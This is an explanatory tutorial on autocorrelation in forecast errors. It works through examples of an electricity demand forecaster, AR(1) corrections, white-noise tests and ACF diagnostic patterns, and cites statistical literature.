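# Autocorrelated Forecast Errors: Diagnosing Unused Information and Correcting for It

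## Forecast errors, autocorrelation and white noise

Forecasting the same quantity repeatedly, such as daily electricity demand or monthly sales, produces a series of errors. Autocorrelation measures how strongly each number in a series is related to earlier ones. When forecast errors are autocorrelated, past errors help predict the next one, and the forecaster can often use them to improve the forecast.

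Suppose a forecaster at an electricity company predicts each day's demand, and her last five predictions were too low by 4, 6, 3, 5 and 7 gigawatt-hours. Her model predicts 200 for tomorrow. If the five misses were due to chance, 200 is still the right forecast. If the model always runs about 5 too low, 205 is better. If misses tend to persist for a few days and then fade, the best forecast is between 200 and 207 and depends mostly on the latest miss of 7.

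Five days are too few to settle the question. If each of her errors were independent and equally likely to fall above or below zero, her forecasts would be too low on all of any given five days one time in 32. Over 100 days, though, she would have about a four in five chance of seeing at least one such run. She needs a longer record and a way to distinguish a constant shortfall, a lingering one and chance.

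### Errors and residuals

The horizon, h, is the number of time steps between making a forecast and the moment it refers to. A forecast made today for tomorrow has h = 1, and forecasters call it a one-step forecast. The forecast error is the actual value minus a forecast that the forecaster made before knowing that value:

e(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

where y(t) is the actual value at time t and ŷ(t) the forecast of it. With this sign convention a positive error means that the forecast was too low.

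*Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, describes a forecast error as "the unpredictable part of an observation". A forecaster's errors should be unpredictable, but they may not be, and checking for autocorrelation is one of the main ways to find out.

A residual resembles a forecast error, but it is the actual value minus the model's fitted value on the data the analyst used to fit the model. The fitted value for an early date can therefore depend on later data. Suppose a series rises from 10 to 20 over six days, and a crude method predicts the average. Fitted to all six days, the method gives 15 for every day. A forecaster working in real time would have had only the average of the days so far.

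| Day | Actual | Fitted value | Residual | Real-time forecast | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | −5 | none | none |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | −3 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 | −1 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 6 |

The residuals average exactly zero, but the forecast errors are all positive and average 4. The residuals alone therefore don't show that the method's forecasts were too low every day it was in use.

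The zero average in the example follows from the fitting method. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* points out that the residuals of any least-squares regression with an intercept sum to zero. Less crude methods also use future observations to compute fitted values. The University of New Mexico's course slides, *Introduction to Time Series Analysis*, include the drift method, which extends the straight line between the first and last observations. Its fitted value for the second day therefore depends on the last observation in the series.

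The gap between residuals and genuine forecast errors depends on the model and the data. For the drift method on the Dow Jones index, *Evaluating forecast accuracy* reports a typical size of 22.5 points for the residuals and 22.7 for genuine one-step errors. The two are close because the method estimates only one number. Forecast errors can also be smaller than residuals. In the University of New Mexico slides, a method that repeats the value from the same quarter a year earlier has residuals of typical size 16.8 on Australian beer production up to 2007, but errors of only 14.3 over the next ten quarters. That method estimates nothing from the data, so the later quarters were probably easier to forecast. Still, residuals usually understate forecast errors, and the risk of this grows with the flexibility of the model, so a correction for forecast errors should be estimated from forecast errors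 rather than residuals.

### Mean, variance and correlation

The forecaster's five errors (4, 6, 3, 5 and 7) have a mean of 5. Bias is a non-zero mean of the forecast errors, so her forecasts appear to have a bias of 5, though five errors are limited evidence. Training slides from DHIS2, a health information platform, note that a business that always underpredicts keeps running out of stock.

The variance measures the spread of the errors around their mean. The five errors differ from their mean by −1, 1, −2, 0 and 2, and the average of the squares of these differences gives a variance of 2. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.4 and is in the original units. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors themselves, with no mean subtracted. It always equals the square of the bias plus the variance. Her MSE is 25 + 2 = 27, so nearly all of it comes from the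 bias. The "typical sizes" of the Dow Jones and beer errors above are square roots of MSEs.

The covariance of two columns of numbers is found by subtracting each column's mean from its entries, multiplying the columns row by row, and averaging the products. It is positive when the two columns tend to be high together and low together. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1.

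For autocorrelation, both columns come from the same series. One column holds the errors and the other holds the errors from k steps earlier, and k is the lag. At lag 1 each day's error sits next to the previous day's, and at lag 7 next to the error from a week before. In symbols, the autocorrelation at lag k is

ρ(k) = E[(e(t) − μ)(e(t−k) − μ)] / σ²

where E means the expected value (the average over the whole process that generates the errors), μ is the mean of the errors and σ² their variance. One variance in the denominator is enough because both columns have the same one. The formula takes for granted that the process is stationary, meaning that its mean and variance stay put and that the covariance of two errors depends only on how far apart they are. Without that, as StatLect's *Autocorrelation* explains, the correlation would depend on the dates as well as on the lag. The whole list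 ρ(1), ρ(2), ρ(3) and so on is the autocorrelation function, or ACF.

The formula subtracts the mean error μ, so a constant bias does not show up as autocorrelation. If a forecaster's errors are 5 plus white noise, they have no autocorrelation, yet adding 5 to each forecast would improve her accuracy. A check for bias can likewise miss autocorrelation.

### White noise and a persistent series

White noise is a series with zero mean, constant variance and no autocorrelation at any lag. Ideally, forecast errors are white noise. One-step forecasts with white-noise errors are unbiased, and no weighted sum of past errors helps predict the next one.

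Definitions of white noise vary in strictness. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *White noise*, require only that the series have no autocorrelation, while Anderson (1977), in *The Box-Jenkins approach to time series analysis*, requires independent draws from a normal distribution. The difference sometimes matters. If large errors tend to follow large errors but their signs are as random as coin tosses, the series has no autocorrelation, yet today's error helps predict the size of tomorrow's.

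Here are two short series of errors:

- Series A: 3, 4, 6, −2, −4, 5, −2, −6, 1, −5
- Series B: 3, 5, 6, 4, 1, −2, −5, −6, −4, −2

The two series contain the same ten numbers in a different order, so they have the same mean (zero), variance and MSE, and any other accuracy measure that ignores order is also the same for both. A rough lag-1 autocorrelation is the sum of the nine products of consecutive numbers divided by the sum of the ten squares, which is 172. It is 3/172, or 0.02, for series A and 143/172, or 0.83, for series B. After a −5 in series A, the next number is hard to predict, but in series B it is most likely negative.

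Series B is persistent, meaning its values stay on one side of zero for a while before crossing it. Climate scientists often call such a series red noise. According to a lecture slide from UC Irvine, red noise is good for forecasts that assume persistence, and white noise has no predictive value.

### The first-order autoregressive model

The simplest model of persistent errors makes each error a fixed fraction of the previous one plus something new:

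e(t) = φe(t−1) + u(t)

Here φ (phi) is a constant between −1 and 1, and u(t) is a shock, a white-noise term uncorrelated with all earlier errors. "Autoregressive" means that the series depends on its own past values, and "first-order" means that it depends directly on only the most recent one. The model assumes that the errors have zero mean. If they have a bias μ, the equation applies to e(t) − μ instead. The errors are white noise when φ = 0, and when φ is close to 1 they drift for a long time before returning to zero.

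The autocorrelations follow from repeated substitution. The same equation holds one day earlier, so φe(t−2) + u(t−1) can replace e(t−1):

e(t) = φ²e(t−2) + φu(t−1) + u(t)

After k steps of this,

e(t) = φᵏe(t−k) + a weighted sum of the k most recent shocks.

All of those shocks arrived after time t−k, so they have no correlation with e(t−k). The covariance between e(t) and e(t−k) is therefore φᵏ times the variance of e(t−k), and dividing by the variance leaves

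ρ(k) = φᵏ

The autocorrelations at lags 1, 2, 3 and so on are φ, φ², φ³ and so on. The equation includes only the previous day's error, but the errors are correlated at every lag because yesterday's error already contains part of the error from the day before.

Anderson simulated a series of 200 values from a model of this kind with a negative φ, so the values tended to flip sign from one step to the next. The fitted coefficient was −0.805. Its first five powers are −0.81, 0.65, −0.52, 0.42 and −0.34, and the autocorrelations he computed from the series were −0.80, 0.67, −0.52, 0.39 and −0.31. The two sets are close, but the series was generated from the model itself.

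In a moving-average model, a shock affects a fixed number of later values and then has no further effect. Anderson simulated a series of this type, also 200 values long, in which each shock lasted one extra step. Its autocorrelation was 0.45 at lag 1 and at most 0.06 in absolute value at lags 2 to 5. Autocorrelations that stop abruptly like this therefore point to a different model than ones that fade gradually.

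### One hundred errors

Suppose the electricity forecaster collects 100 of her past one-step errors. Their standard deviation is 5, and their autocorrelations at lags 1 to 5 are about 0.60, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.08. These are the first five powers of 0.6 to two decimals, so a first-order autoregressive model with φ = 0.6 describes them very well, though real samples of 100 errors seldom match a model this closely.

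T is the number of errors, here 100, and h is 1. She never observes ρ, the true autocorrelation of the process that generates the errors. The five numbers she computed are sample autocorrelations, r(1) to r(5), and another 100 days from the same process would give somewhat different ones. φ is a parameter of the model, and in this model it equals ρ(1). If she adds a fraction of yesterday's error to tomorrow's forecast, that fraction is a correction coefficient, b, which she has to choose and may choose badly.

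Under the model, the variance of her error e(t) is φ² times the variance of e(t−1), plus the variance of the shock. Since the errors have the same variance σ² every day, the shock has variance (1 − φ²)σ² = 0.64 × 25 = 16, and so a standard deviation of 4. The remaining 9 units of variance carry over from the day before.

### The origin of residual checking

Checking residuals for leftover structure became a standard step in model building after the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control* in 1970. *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1997) traces autoregressive models to Yule in 1926 and moving-average models to Slutsky in 1937, and adds that fitting them to real data had to wait for the affordable computers of the mid-1960s. Box and Jenkins's routine was to pick a candidate model, estimate its parameters,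 and test whether the residuals were white noise, starting again with another candidate if they were not. In the same year, Box and David Pierce warned that even when the model is right, the residuals' autocorrelations at short lags tend to be closer to zero than those of the true errors, so analysts who judge them by the usual standard overlook bad fits. Makridakis and Hibon observe that analysts could nearly always find some model with random-looking residuals, yet in large comparisons on later data the Box–Jenkins models did worse on average than simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values. Anderson reports a suggestion from the econometrician Clive Granger to wait for the actual values and then examine the forecast errors themselves for systematic patterns, which avoids the weakness of residuals.

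## Why a predictable error means unused information

The electricity forecaster's 100 errors have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.60. She knew yesterday's error when she made today's forecast, so she could have used it to make a better one. This follows from a theorem about the best possible forecast, which applies when the forecaster wants the lowest MSE and learns each error before making the next forecast.

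### The best forecast and its error

The information set, I, is everything the forecaster could use when she made the forecast: past demand, weather reports, her own earlier forecasts. The conditional mean, m(t), is the average of y(t) over all the situations in which she would have had exactly this information. Let f(t) be any other forecast that she could compute from the same information. Its error splits into two parts:

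y(t) − f(t) = [y(t) − m(t)] + [m(t) − f(t)]

The second bracket is a fixed number once the information is given. The first averages zero, by the definition of m(t). So when she squares both sides and takes the average, the cross-product drops out:

E[(y(t) − f(t))² | I] = E[(y(t) − m(t))² | I] + (m(t) − f(t))²

where "| I" means "given the information set". No forecast can change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if f(t) = m(t). The conditional mean is therefore the best forecast under squared-error loss, that is, when the cost of a miss is proportional to its square. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, gives a proof along these lines. It needs very little from the series itself. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, require only that its mean and variance be finite.

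The error of this best forecast, e(t) = y(t) − m(t), averages zero whatever the information is. Let z be any number in the information set, such as yesterday's temperature. Among situations with the same information, z is constant and e(t) averages zero, so their product also averages zero. This holds for every possible state of the information, so E[z·e(t)] = 0 overall, and z is uncorrelated with the error. Statisticians call this property orthogonality.

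Yesterday's error is one such z, as is every earlier error, because the forecaster knows both past demand and her forecasts of it. The errors of the best one-step forecasts therefore have zero mean and no autocorrelation at any lag. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, regard unpredictability from available information as the key property of optimal forecast errors, from which all the others follow.

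The theorem implies that if past errors correlate with the next one, the base forecast was not the conditional mean, and the same information supports a better forecast. The forecasts may still be right on average. According to OTexts, regressions with autocorrelated errors give unbiased forecasts, but usually with wider prediction intervals than necessary. The diagnosis applies only if the past errors were available when the forecast was made, so forecasts made several steps ahead can have correlated errors without being faulty.

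### How much a correction gains

The simplest way to use the last error is to add a fraction b of it to the next forecast. If her last error was 7 and b is 0.6, the forecaster adds 4.2 and turns a forecast of 200 into 204.2. The new error is e(t) − b·e(t−1). Suppose the errors have zero mean and variance σ². The average of the squared new error then has three pieces: σ² from e(t), b²σ² from the fraction of e(t−1), and −2bρσ² from the product of the two, where ρ is the lag-1 autocorrelation. Together,

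new MSE = σ²(1 + b² − 2bρ)

The bracket also equals (1 − ρ²) + (b − ρ)². Its smallest value is 1 − ρ², at b = ρ, and any other coefficient adds (b − ρ)². In the running example ρ is 0.6, so the best correction cuts the MSE from 25 to 0.64 × 25 = 16 and the typical error from 5 to 4. Under the first-order model, 16 is also the variance of the shock, so past errors cannot be used to reduce the MSE further.

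The correction beats the base forecast when b² − 2bρ is negative, which for positive b means ρ must exceed b/2. A forecaster who uses b = 0.6 makes her forecasts worse if the true autocorrelation is below 0.3, even if it is positive. The MSEs below all assume an uncorrected MSE of 25.

| Coefficient b | MSE if ρ = 0.6 | MSE if ρ = 0.2 | MSE if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 18.25 | 24.25 | 27.25 |
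| 0.6 | 16 | 28 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 25 | 49 | 61 |

A coefficient that is too small is safer than one that is too large. At ρ = 0.6, b = 0.3 gives three quarters of the possible reduction in mean squared error, and if ρ turns out to be zero, it increases the error by only a quarter as much as b = 0.6 would.

Economic forecasters have long added the whole of the last error (b = 1) to the next forecast, a practice called intercept correction. By the formula, this helps only if ρ is above one half. Clements tries it on yearly forecasts of an output index for gas, electricity and water from 1950 to 1965, after adjusting them for past bias. Adding the last error reduced the sum of squared errors from 211.9 to 121.1 for a straight-line trend model but raised it from 77.0 to 111.4 for an exponential trend model. This fits the formula, since the lag-1 autocorrelations, computed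 roughly from the errors he lists, are 0.71 for the first model and 0.47 for the second. Subtracting each listed error from the next gives corrected sums of about 81 and 80, so his correction must have differed in some detail, but the sums still fall for the first model and rise for the second.

### The information set matters

"Unused" always means unused relative to some information set. Diebold and Lopez distinguish partial optimality, where the error is unpredictable from some of the available information, from full optimality, where the error is unpredictable from all of it. In practice, a forecaster can only test partial optimality, using larger and larger information sets. Two forecasts of the same quantity can each be the best possible given the information they use, even if one is much more accurate than the other.

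An example shows how this applies to autocorrelation. Let the signal x(t) follow a first-order autoregressive model with coefficient 0.8 and variance 1. The forecaster observes only y(t), which is x(t) plus independent noise of variance 0.25, as from an imprecise meter. All the shocks are normally distributed.

Suppose she forecasts y(t) from y(t−1) alone. The variance of y is 1.25 and the covariance of neighbouring values is 0.8, so the best forecast is 0.8/1.25 = 0.64 times the last value. By the theorem, the forecast error is uncorrelated with y(t−1), but it can be correlated with y(t−2), which she did not use. Their covariance is 0.64 − 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.128. The previous error was y(t−1) − 0.64y(t−2), so its covariance with the current error is −0.64 × 0.128 = −0.082. The errors have variance 0.738, so their lag-1 autocorrelation is about −0.11.

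The forecast is optimal given one past value, but its errors are still correlated, which is possible because the last error contains y(t−2), a value the forecast doesn't use. Adding −0.11 times the last error to the forecast removes ρ², or about 1.2%, of the error variance, leaving 0.729. Using y(t−2) directly, with its own coefficient, lowers the variance to 0.716, and using the entire past lowers it to 0.714.

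Once the forecaster has a long record, the best forecast based on the entire past is 0.8 times the previous forecast plus 0.52 times the previous error. This forecast already gives past errors the right weight, so they can't improve it further, and its own errors are uncorrelated.

*TEFL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes feeding past errors back into neural-network forecasters, argues that correlated errors are more or less unavoidable. In its theoretical section, a hidden signal evolves by a nonlinear rule, the forecaster observes it with noise, and even an "oracle" that computes the true conditional mean leaves correlated errors. But this oracle conditions only on y(t−1), like the one-value forecaster in the example above. By the theorem, an oracle that conditioned on the whole past would have uncorrelated errors. Nonlinearity isn't the cause, since the example above is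 linear and shows the same effect.

They add that the correlation persists when the forecast uses several past values. This is strictly true, because any finite window leaves something out, but the correlation can become tiny. In the example, a forecast from the last two values has errors with a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.008, and correcting them would remove less than 0.01% of their variance. The forecasters in their experiments use windows of 96 values. If correcting those forecasters helps a good deal, imperfect training and changes in the data over time are likelier reasons than the finite window.

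The proof also contains a mistake. For small noise, Huang and colleagues put the covariance of neighbouring errors at minus the average slope of the rule times the noise variance. In the example this gives −0.20, but the exact value is −0.082. The discrepancy remains when the noise is smaller. With a noise variance of 0.01, their formula gives −0.0080 and the exact value is −0.0050. The best forecast shrinks the last observation towards the mean to allow for noise, and this shrinkage correlates with the previous error, which adds a term to the covariance. The proof omits that term, although it is of the same order of magnitude as the one it keeps. In the example, the formula still gives the correct sign.

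Their second result is that the correction reduces the MSE by ρ² times the variance once there are enough errors to estimate the coefficient. This is better supported and agrees with the formula above, but it can require many errors. An estimate of b from T errors typically misses ρ by about 1/√T, which adds about 1/T of the variance to the MSE. At ρ = −0.11, the forecaster needs some 80 errors before the correction's gain offsets this added error.

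### White errors that are still predictable

Correlated errors mean unused information, but some can remain even when the errors are uncorrelated, because autocorrelation measures only linear relations between an error and one earlier error. If the errors are jointly normal, no other relation among them is possible, so zero autocorrelation at every lag shows that past errors can't help predict later ones. Without joint normality, past errors can still help even when every autocorrelation is zero.

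A standard example is

e(t) = u(t) + αu(t−1)u(t−2)

where the shocks u are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. To find the lag-1 covariance, multiply e(t) by e(t−1) and take the average. Each of the four resulting terms contains at least one shock that appears only once, and since that shock averages zero and is independent of the rest, the whole term averages zero. The same happens at every other lag, so e(t) is white noise. Yet the term αu(t−1)u(t−2) is already settled before time t. With s = 1 and α = 0.5, the errors have variance 1.25, and a forecaster who knew the past shocks could bring it down to 1, a cut of 20%.

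The dependence shows up in triples of errors. If α is positive, a positive error tends to follow two errors of the same sign, and a negative error tends to follow two of opposite sign. The last error alone doesn't help predict the next one, because the error before it was equally likely to have either sign. Sornette and Pisarenko, in *Properties of a Simple Bilinear Stochastic Model*, study this process as a model of financial returns and use the average of e(t)e(t−1)e(t−2) to detect the dependence. That average is αs⁴ (they print s³, which is the same when s = 1).

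The pattern is harder to exploit than to detect because the forecaster observes the errors but not the shocks. She can add a multiple of e(t−1)e(t−2) to her forecast, and with α = 0.5 and normal shocks the best multiple is about 0.23. This removes 9% of the variance, compared with the 20% she could remove if she knew the shocks. To remove the rest, she must compute the shocks one after another from u(t) = e(t) − αu(t−1)u(t−2), starting from a guess about the first two. Sornette and Pisarenko find that this recursion becomes unstable when α is large, so a small mistake in the starting values can grow explosively.

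Other white series can also be predicted from their past. Clements describes a bilinear model due to Granger and Andersen, in which each value depends on the product of an earlier value and an earlier shock. A nonlinear forecast can remove up to half of the variance in this model. Lanne, Meitz and Saikkonen (2012), in *Testing for Predictability in a Noninvertible ARMA Model*, develop tests for "all-pass" processes, whose autoregressive and moving-average parts offset each other so that all the autocorrelations are zero. If the shocks are not normal, past values still help to predict the next one nonlinearly.

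Even in a linear setting, forecast errors can be white noise while useful information goes unused. Granger's simplest example, from 1983, is an omitted variable that is itself white noise. Suppose a steelworks decides each evening, as if by tossing a coin, whether to run its furnaces the next day, and publishes the decision. Running them puts demand 3 gigawatt-hours above the electricity forecaster's prediction, and idling them puts it 3 below. Her other errors are white noise with variance 16, so her total error variance is 9 + 16 = 25, as in the running example. Every autocorrelation is zero because each decision is independent of the last, so she could not find the problem by studying her past errors. If she used the announcement, her MSE would fall to 16.

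Comparing the errors with outside variables can reveal this kind of omission. OTexts recommends plotting residuals against predictors that are not in the model, and adding a predictor if a pattern appears. This check can still miss something. Clements gives a case in which the next value depends on the product of the last value and an outside variable but is uncorrelated with either one alone.

### Errors whose size is predictable

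White errors can still cluster by size, which is common in financial series and is called volatility clustering. The economist Robert Engle's ARCH model of 1982 (the name stands for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, or changing variance) makes the variance of each error depend on the square of the last:

e(t) = σ(t)z(t), with σ²(t) = ω + αe(t−1)²

where ω and α are constants and the z(t) are independent draws with mean zero and variance 1. With ω = 12.5 and α = 0.5, the long-run variance is 25. After an error of 0 the next error has variance 12.5, and after an error of 10 it has variance 62.5.

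The squared errors are autocorrelated here, but the errors themselves are not. Given the past, e(t) still averages zero, because z(t) does. The point forecast is therefore already the conditional mean, and no correction can lower its MSE. The forecaster can, however, use the size of the last error to set the range around the forecast. If z is normal, her 95% interval should extend about 7 either side of the forecast after an error of 0, and about 15.5 after an error of 10. A fixed interval would be too wide on quiet days and too narrow on turbulent ones. This is why Diebold and Lopez stress that optimal errors need not be independent.

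Correlated squared errors don't prove that the mean is unpredictable, however. The process with αu(t−1)u(t−2) also has them, at lags 1 and 2, and its mean is predictable. They show that the errors depend on each other in some way, and the forecaster has to look at the errors' signs as well as their sizes to learn how.

### Forecasts that are biased on purpose

The theorem assumes that the loss from an error is its square, so a miss of 5 is equally bad in either direction. Often one direction is worse. One of Granger's examples, which Clements retells, is a bank deciding how large a computer to buy. If the bank overestimates its future business, it wastes money, and if it underestimates, it can't process its accounts.

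Suppose that each gigawatt-hour of shortfall costs the electricity company three times as much as a gigawatt-hour of surplus. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that the best forecast for such costs is a quantile of the distribution of outcomes. Here that quantile is the level demand will stay below with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 75%. If the unpredictable part of demand is normal with standard deviation 4, that level is 0.67 × 4 = 2.7 above the conditional mean. The errors then average −2.7, and the MSE is 23.3 instead of 16. Removing this bias would lower the MSE but raise the company's average cost by about a quarter.

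The best amount of bias depends on how uncertain the outcome is. Linex, another common loss function, rises exponentially on one side of zero error and roughly linearly on the other. Christoffersen and Diebold find that under linex loss, the best forecast of a normally distributed outcome is the conditional mean plus (a/2) times the conditional variance, where a measures the asymmetry. When volatility changes over time, the best bias changes too.

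If volatility is also persistent, so is the bias, and the errors of an optimal forecast become autocorrelated. This is a true exception to the rule, since the forecaster has used all the available information, but it is probably a small one. Suppose the standard deviation of demand switches between 2 and 6, spending half its time at each and staying there for long spells. Under the three-to-one costs, the best bias switches between about 1.3 and 4.0. This switching contributes 1.8 of the errors' total variance of 21.8, so the lag-1 autocorrelation can't exceed about 0.08, which is too small to explain an autocorrelation of 0.60.

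Even when costs are asymmetric, some features of the forecast error should be unpredictable. For the electricity company, demand should exceed the forecast on a quarter of days, and nothing in the information set should help predict which days. Patton and Timmermann use the same idea to test forecasts when the analyst does not know the forecaster's costs. They also prove that if only the mean of the series changes over time and the costs depend only on the error, the errors of optimal one-step forecasts may be biased but can't be autocorrelated, whatever the shape of the cost function.

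Their example is the median quarterly inflation forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1983 to 2003. Its 84 errors average −0.35, nearly five standard errors below zero, so the forecasts were too high on average and fail the test of optimality under squared-error loss. But the errors show no significant autocorrelation and no sign of changing variance, as we would expect if forecasters preferred overestimating inflation to underestimating it. A constant mistake would produce the same pattern, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the errors alone.

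## Computing, reading and testing the autocorrelation of errors

The electricity forecaster has 100 one-step errors and wants to know whether they contain usable information. She plots them in time order, computes their sample autocorrelations, compares each with the range white noise would produce, and then runs a joint test over several lags.

### Collecting and plotting the errors

The list should hold forecast errors, not residuals. All the forecasts need the same horizon, because errors of forecasts several days ahead overlap. The dates should be evenly spaced.

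If a day is missing, it is safest to leave the gap and drop the pairs that involve it. Closing the gap would pair errors that were two days apart, and filling it creates autocorrelation. If the errors are white noise, for example, replacing every tenth one with the average of its two neighbours produces a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.1, because each replacement contains half of each neighbour. *Check that residuals from a time series model look like white noise*, Hyndman's function for the statistical language R, interpolates across gaps in this way before running the test.

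In the plot, the errors of a sound forecast form a level band of constant width around zero. A slope, a jump, a widening band or a lone extreme value would distort the numbers computed later. For example, one mistyped error of 50 among her 100 errors would add 2,500 to a sum of squares of about 2,500, roughly halving every autocorrelation and turning 0.60 into about 0.30. *Model Diagnostics*, a chapter of a time series textbook, describes a model of monthly oil prices with two or three early residuals more than three standard deviations from zero, and recommends going back to those months to find out what moved the price.

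### The sample autocorrelation by hand

The sample autocorrelation has the same form as ρ(k), with sums over the data in place of expected values:

r(k) = Σ (e(t) − ē)(e(t−k) − ē) / Σ (e(t) − ē)²

where ē is the mean of the T errors. The upper sum starts at t = k + 1, because the first k errors have no earlier partner. The lower sum covers all T errors.

Here is the calculation at lag 1 for ten days of errors with a mean of 2.

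| Day | Error | Deviation from mean | Previous deviation | Product | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| 7 | −3 | −5 | −1 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | −2 | −4 | −5 | 20 | 16 |
| 9 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
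| Sum | 20 | 0 | | 69 | 106 |

So r(1) = 69/106 = 0.65. Shifting the column by two days gives r(2) = 27/106 = 0.25. If she had not subtracted the mean, she would have got a higher value at lag 1, 107/146 = 0.73, because a constant bias makes neighbouring errors look alike.

Subtracting the sample mean biases r(1) slightly downward. The deviations must sum to zero, so if one is high, the others must be slightly low on average. For white noise, the average value of r(1) is therefore −1/T instead of zero. With 100 errors the bias is −0.01, which hardly matters for one series but can matter when an analyst averages r(1) over many series.

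### The bands

Even white noise has sample autocorrelations that are not exactly zero. If two errors are independent and each has variance σ², their product has variance σ⁴, and the average of T such products has variance σ⁴/T. Dividing that average by σ² gives a correlation with standard deviation 1/√T. For large T the sample autocorrelations are also approximately normal, so about 95% of them fall within ±1.96/√T.

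With 100 errors the band is ±0.196. The forecaster's autocorrelations of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.22 at lags 1 to 3 lie outside it, and 0.13 and 0.08 at lags 4 and 5 lie inside. IBM's *Guide to ACF/PACF Plots* advises that an analyst may ignore values within the bands but need not if they continue the pattern of the significant ones, as these two do. The band for the ten-day example is ±0.62, so its r(1) of 0.65 is only just significant.

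In white noise, about one autocorrelation in 20 falls outside the band by chance, so a forecaster who inspects 20 lags has about a 64% chance of finding at least one outside it. IBM's guide recommends ignoring a lone significant value at a high lag, unless the lag is seasonal.

The band is centred on zero and shows the range expected for white noise, so it is not a margin of error for an autocorrelation that really exists. If her errors follow the first-order model with φ = 0.6, the standard deviation of r(1) is about √(1 − φ²)/√T = 0.08, so a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.44 to 0.76. At long lags the sample autocorrelations vary more than those of white noise, with a standard deviation near 0.146, so about 18% of them would fall outside ±0.196 even though the true values there are practically zero. Neighbouring sample autocorrelations also tend to move together, so they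 can form waves at lags 10 to 20 that the true autocorrelations do not have.

### Narrower bands after fitting a model

Box and Pierce's warning that residual autocorrelations at short lags run too close to zero has a simple explanation. Suppose an analyst fits a first-order autoregressive model to a series by least squares. The fitting makes the residuals uncorrelated with the previous value of the series. That value is the previous shock, plus φ times the shock before it, plus φ² times the one before that, and so on. The residual autocorrelations therefore approximately satisfy

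r(1) + φr(2) + φ²r(3) + … = 0

This restriction weighs most heavily on lag 1. When the model is correct, the variance of the residual autocorrelation at lag k is about

[1 − (1 − φ²)φ²ᵏ⁻²] / T

which at lag 1 is just φ²/T. With φ = 0.6 and T = 100, the 95% bands are ±0.118 at lag 1, ±0.172 at lag 2 and ±0.188 at lag 3, and after that they approach ±0.196. A residual autocorrelation of 0.15 at lag 1 would look harmless against the usual band, but it is 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

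Correcting the standard error matters in an example from *Model Diagnostics*, where a second-order autoregressive model of Canadian hare numbers leaves residual autocorrelations of −0.261 at lag 1 and −0.318 at lag 4. The lag 1 value is about one and a half standard errors from zero using the usual standard error of about 0.17, but about two using the corrected one of 0.131. (The chapter divides by 35, but the series has only 31 years, which makes the second ratio 1.9.) *Model Diagnostics* judges the evidence of autocorrelation insufficient, but notes that a third-order model fits better and leaves less autocorrelation.

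The electricity forecaster can use the ordinary bands for her 100 errors because she did not fit any coefficients to them. If she fits a model to the errors and examines its residuals, she needs the narrower bands.

### Patterns and their likely causes

Once some autocorrelations are clearly real, their pattern gives a clue to the cause.

| Pattern in the ACF | Typical values | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
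| Geometric decay | 0.60, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 | The model adapts too slowly, or omits a persistent influence such as a spell of weather |
| Positive at lag 1, then about zero | 0.45, 0.02, −0.04 | A shock affects one further period, or some data arrive a period late |
| Spikes at multiples of a season | 0.52 at lags 7, 14 and 21 | The model misses a weekly, quarterly or yearly pattern |
| Very slow, almost straight decline | 0.49 at lag 1, 0.35 at lag 10 | The level of the errors has jumped or is trending |
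| Negative at lag 1, then about zero | −0.50, 0.01, 0.03 | The forecasts overreact to the latest value |
| Alternating signs that fade | −0.80, 0.64, −0.51 | Each miss provokes an overshoot the other way |
| One spike at an odd, high lag | 0.22 at lag 17 | Chance |

The seasonal values assume that the electricity forecasts are 12 gigawatt-hours too high every Sunday and that the errors are otherwise white noise with variance 16. The Sunday pattern adds 17.6 to the variance, so the autocorrelation is 17.6/33.6 = 0.52 at every multiple of 7 and about −0.09 at all other lags. A forecaster who looked only at lags 1 to 6 would conclude that the errors were nearly white. *Model Diagnostics* recommends special attention to lags 12 and 24 for monthly data and lags 4 and 8 for quarterly data.

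A jump in the level of the errors makes their sample autocorrelation decline slowly. If a forecaster's errors average −5 for 50 days and +5 for the next 50, with white noise of standard deviation 5 around those levels, the sample autocorrelation at lag k is about 0.5 × (1 − 3k/100). It is still 0.35 at lag 10, where a first-order process with φ = 0.6 would have an autocorrelation of 0.006. A slow drift gives a similar ACF, so she has to look at a plot of the errors over time to tell them apart.

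Error autocorrelations that decline slowly can also indicate a problem with the model itself. OTexts regresses Australian air passenger numbers on rice production in Guinea. Both series trend upwards, so the regression explains 96% of the variance, but it leaves highly autocorrelated residuals. Regressions like this can give reasonable forecasts in the short term, but they generally fail later.

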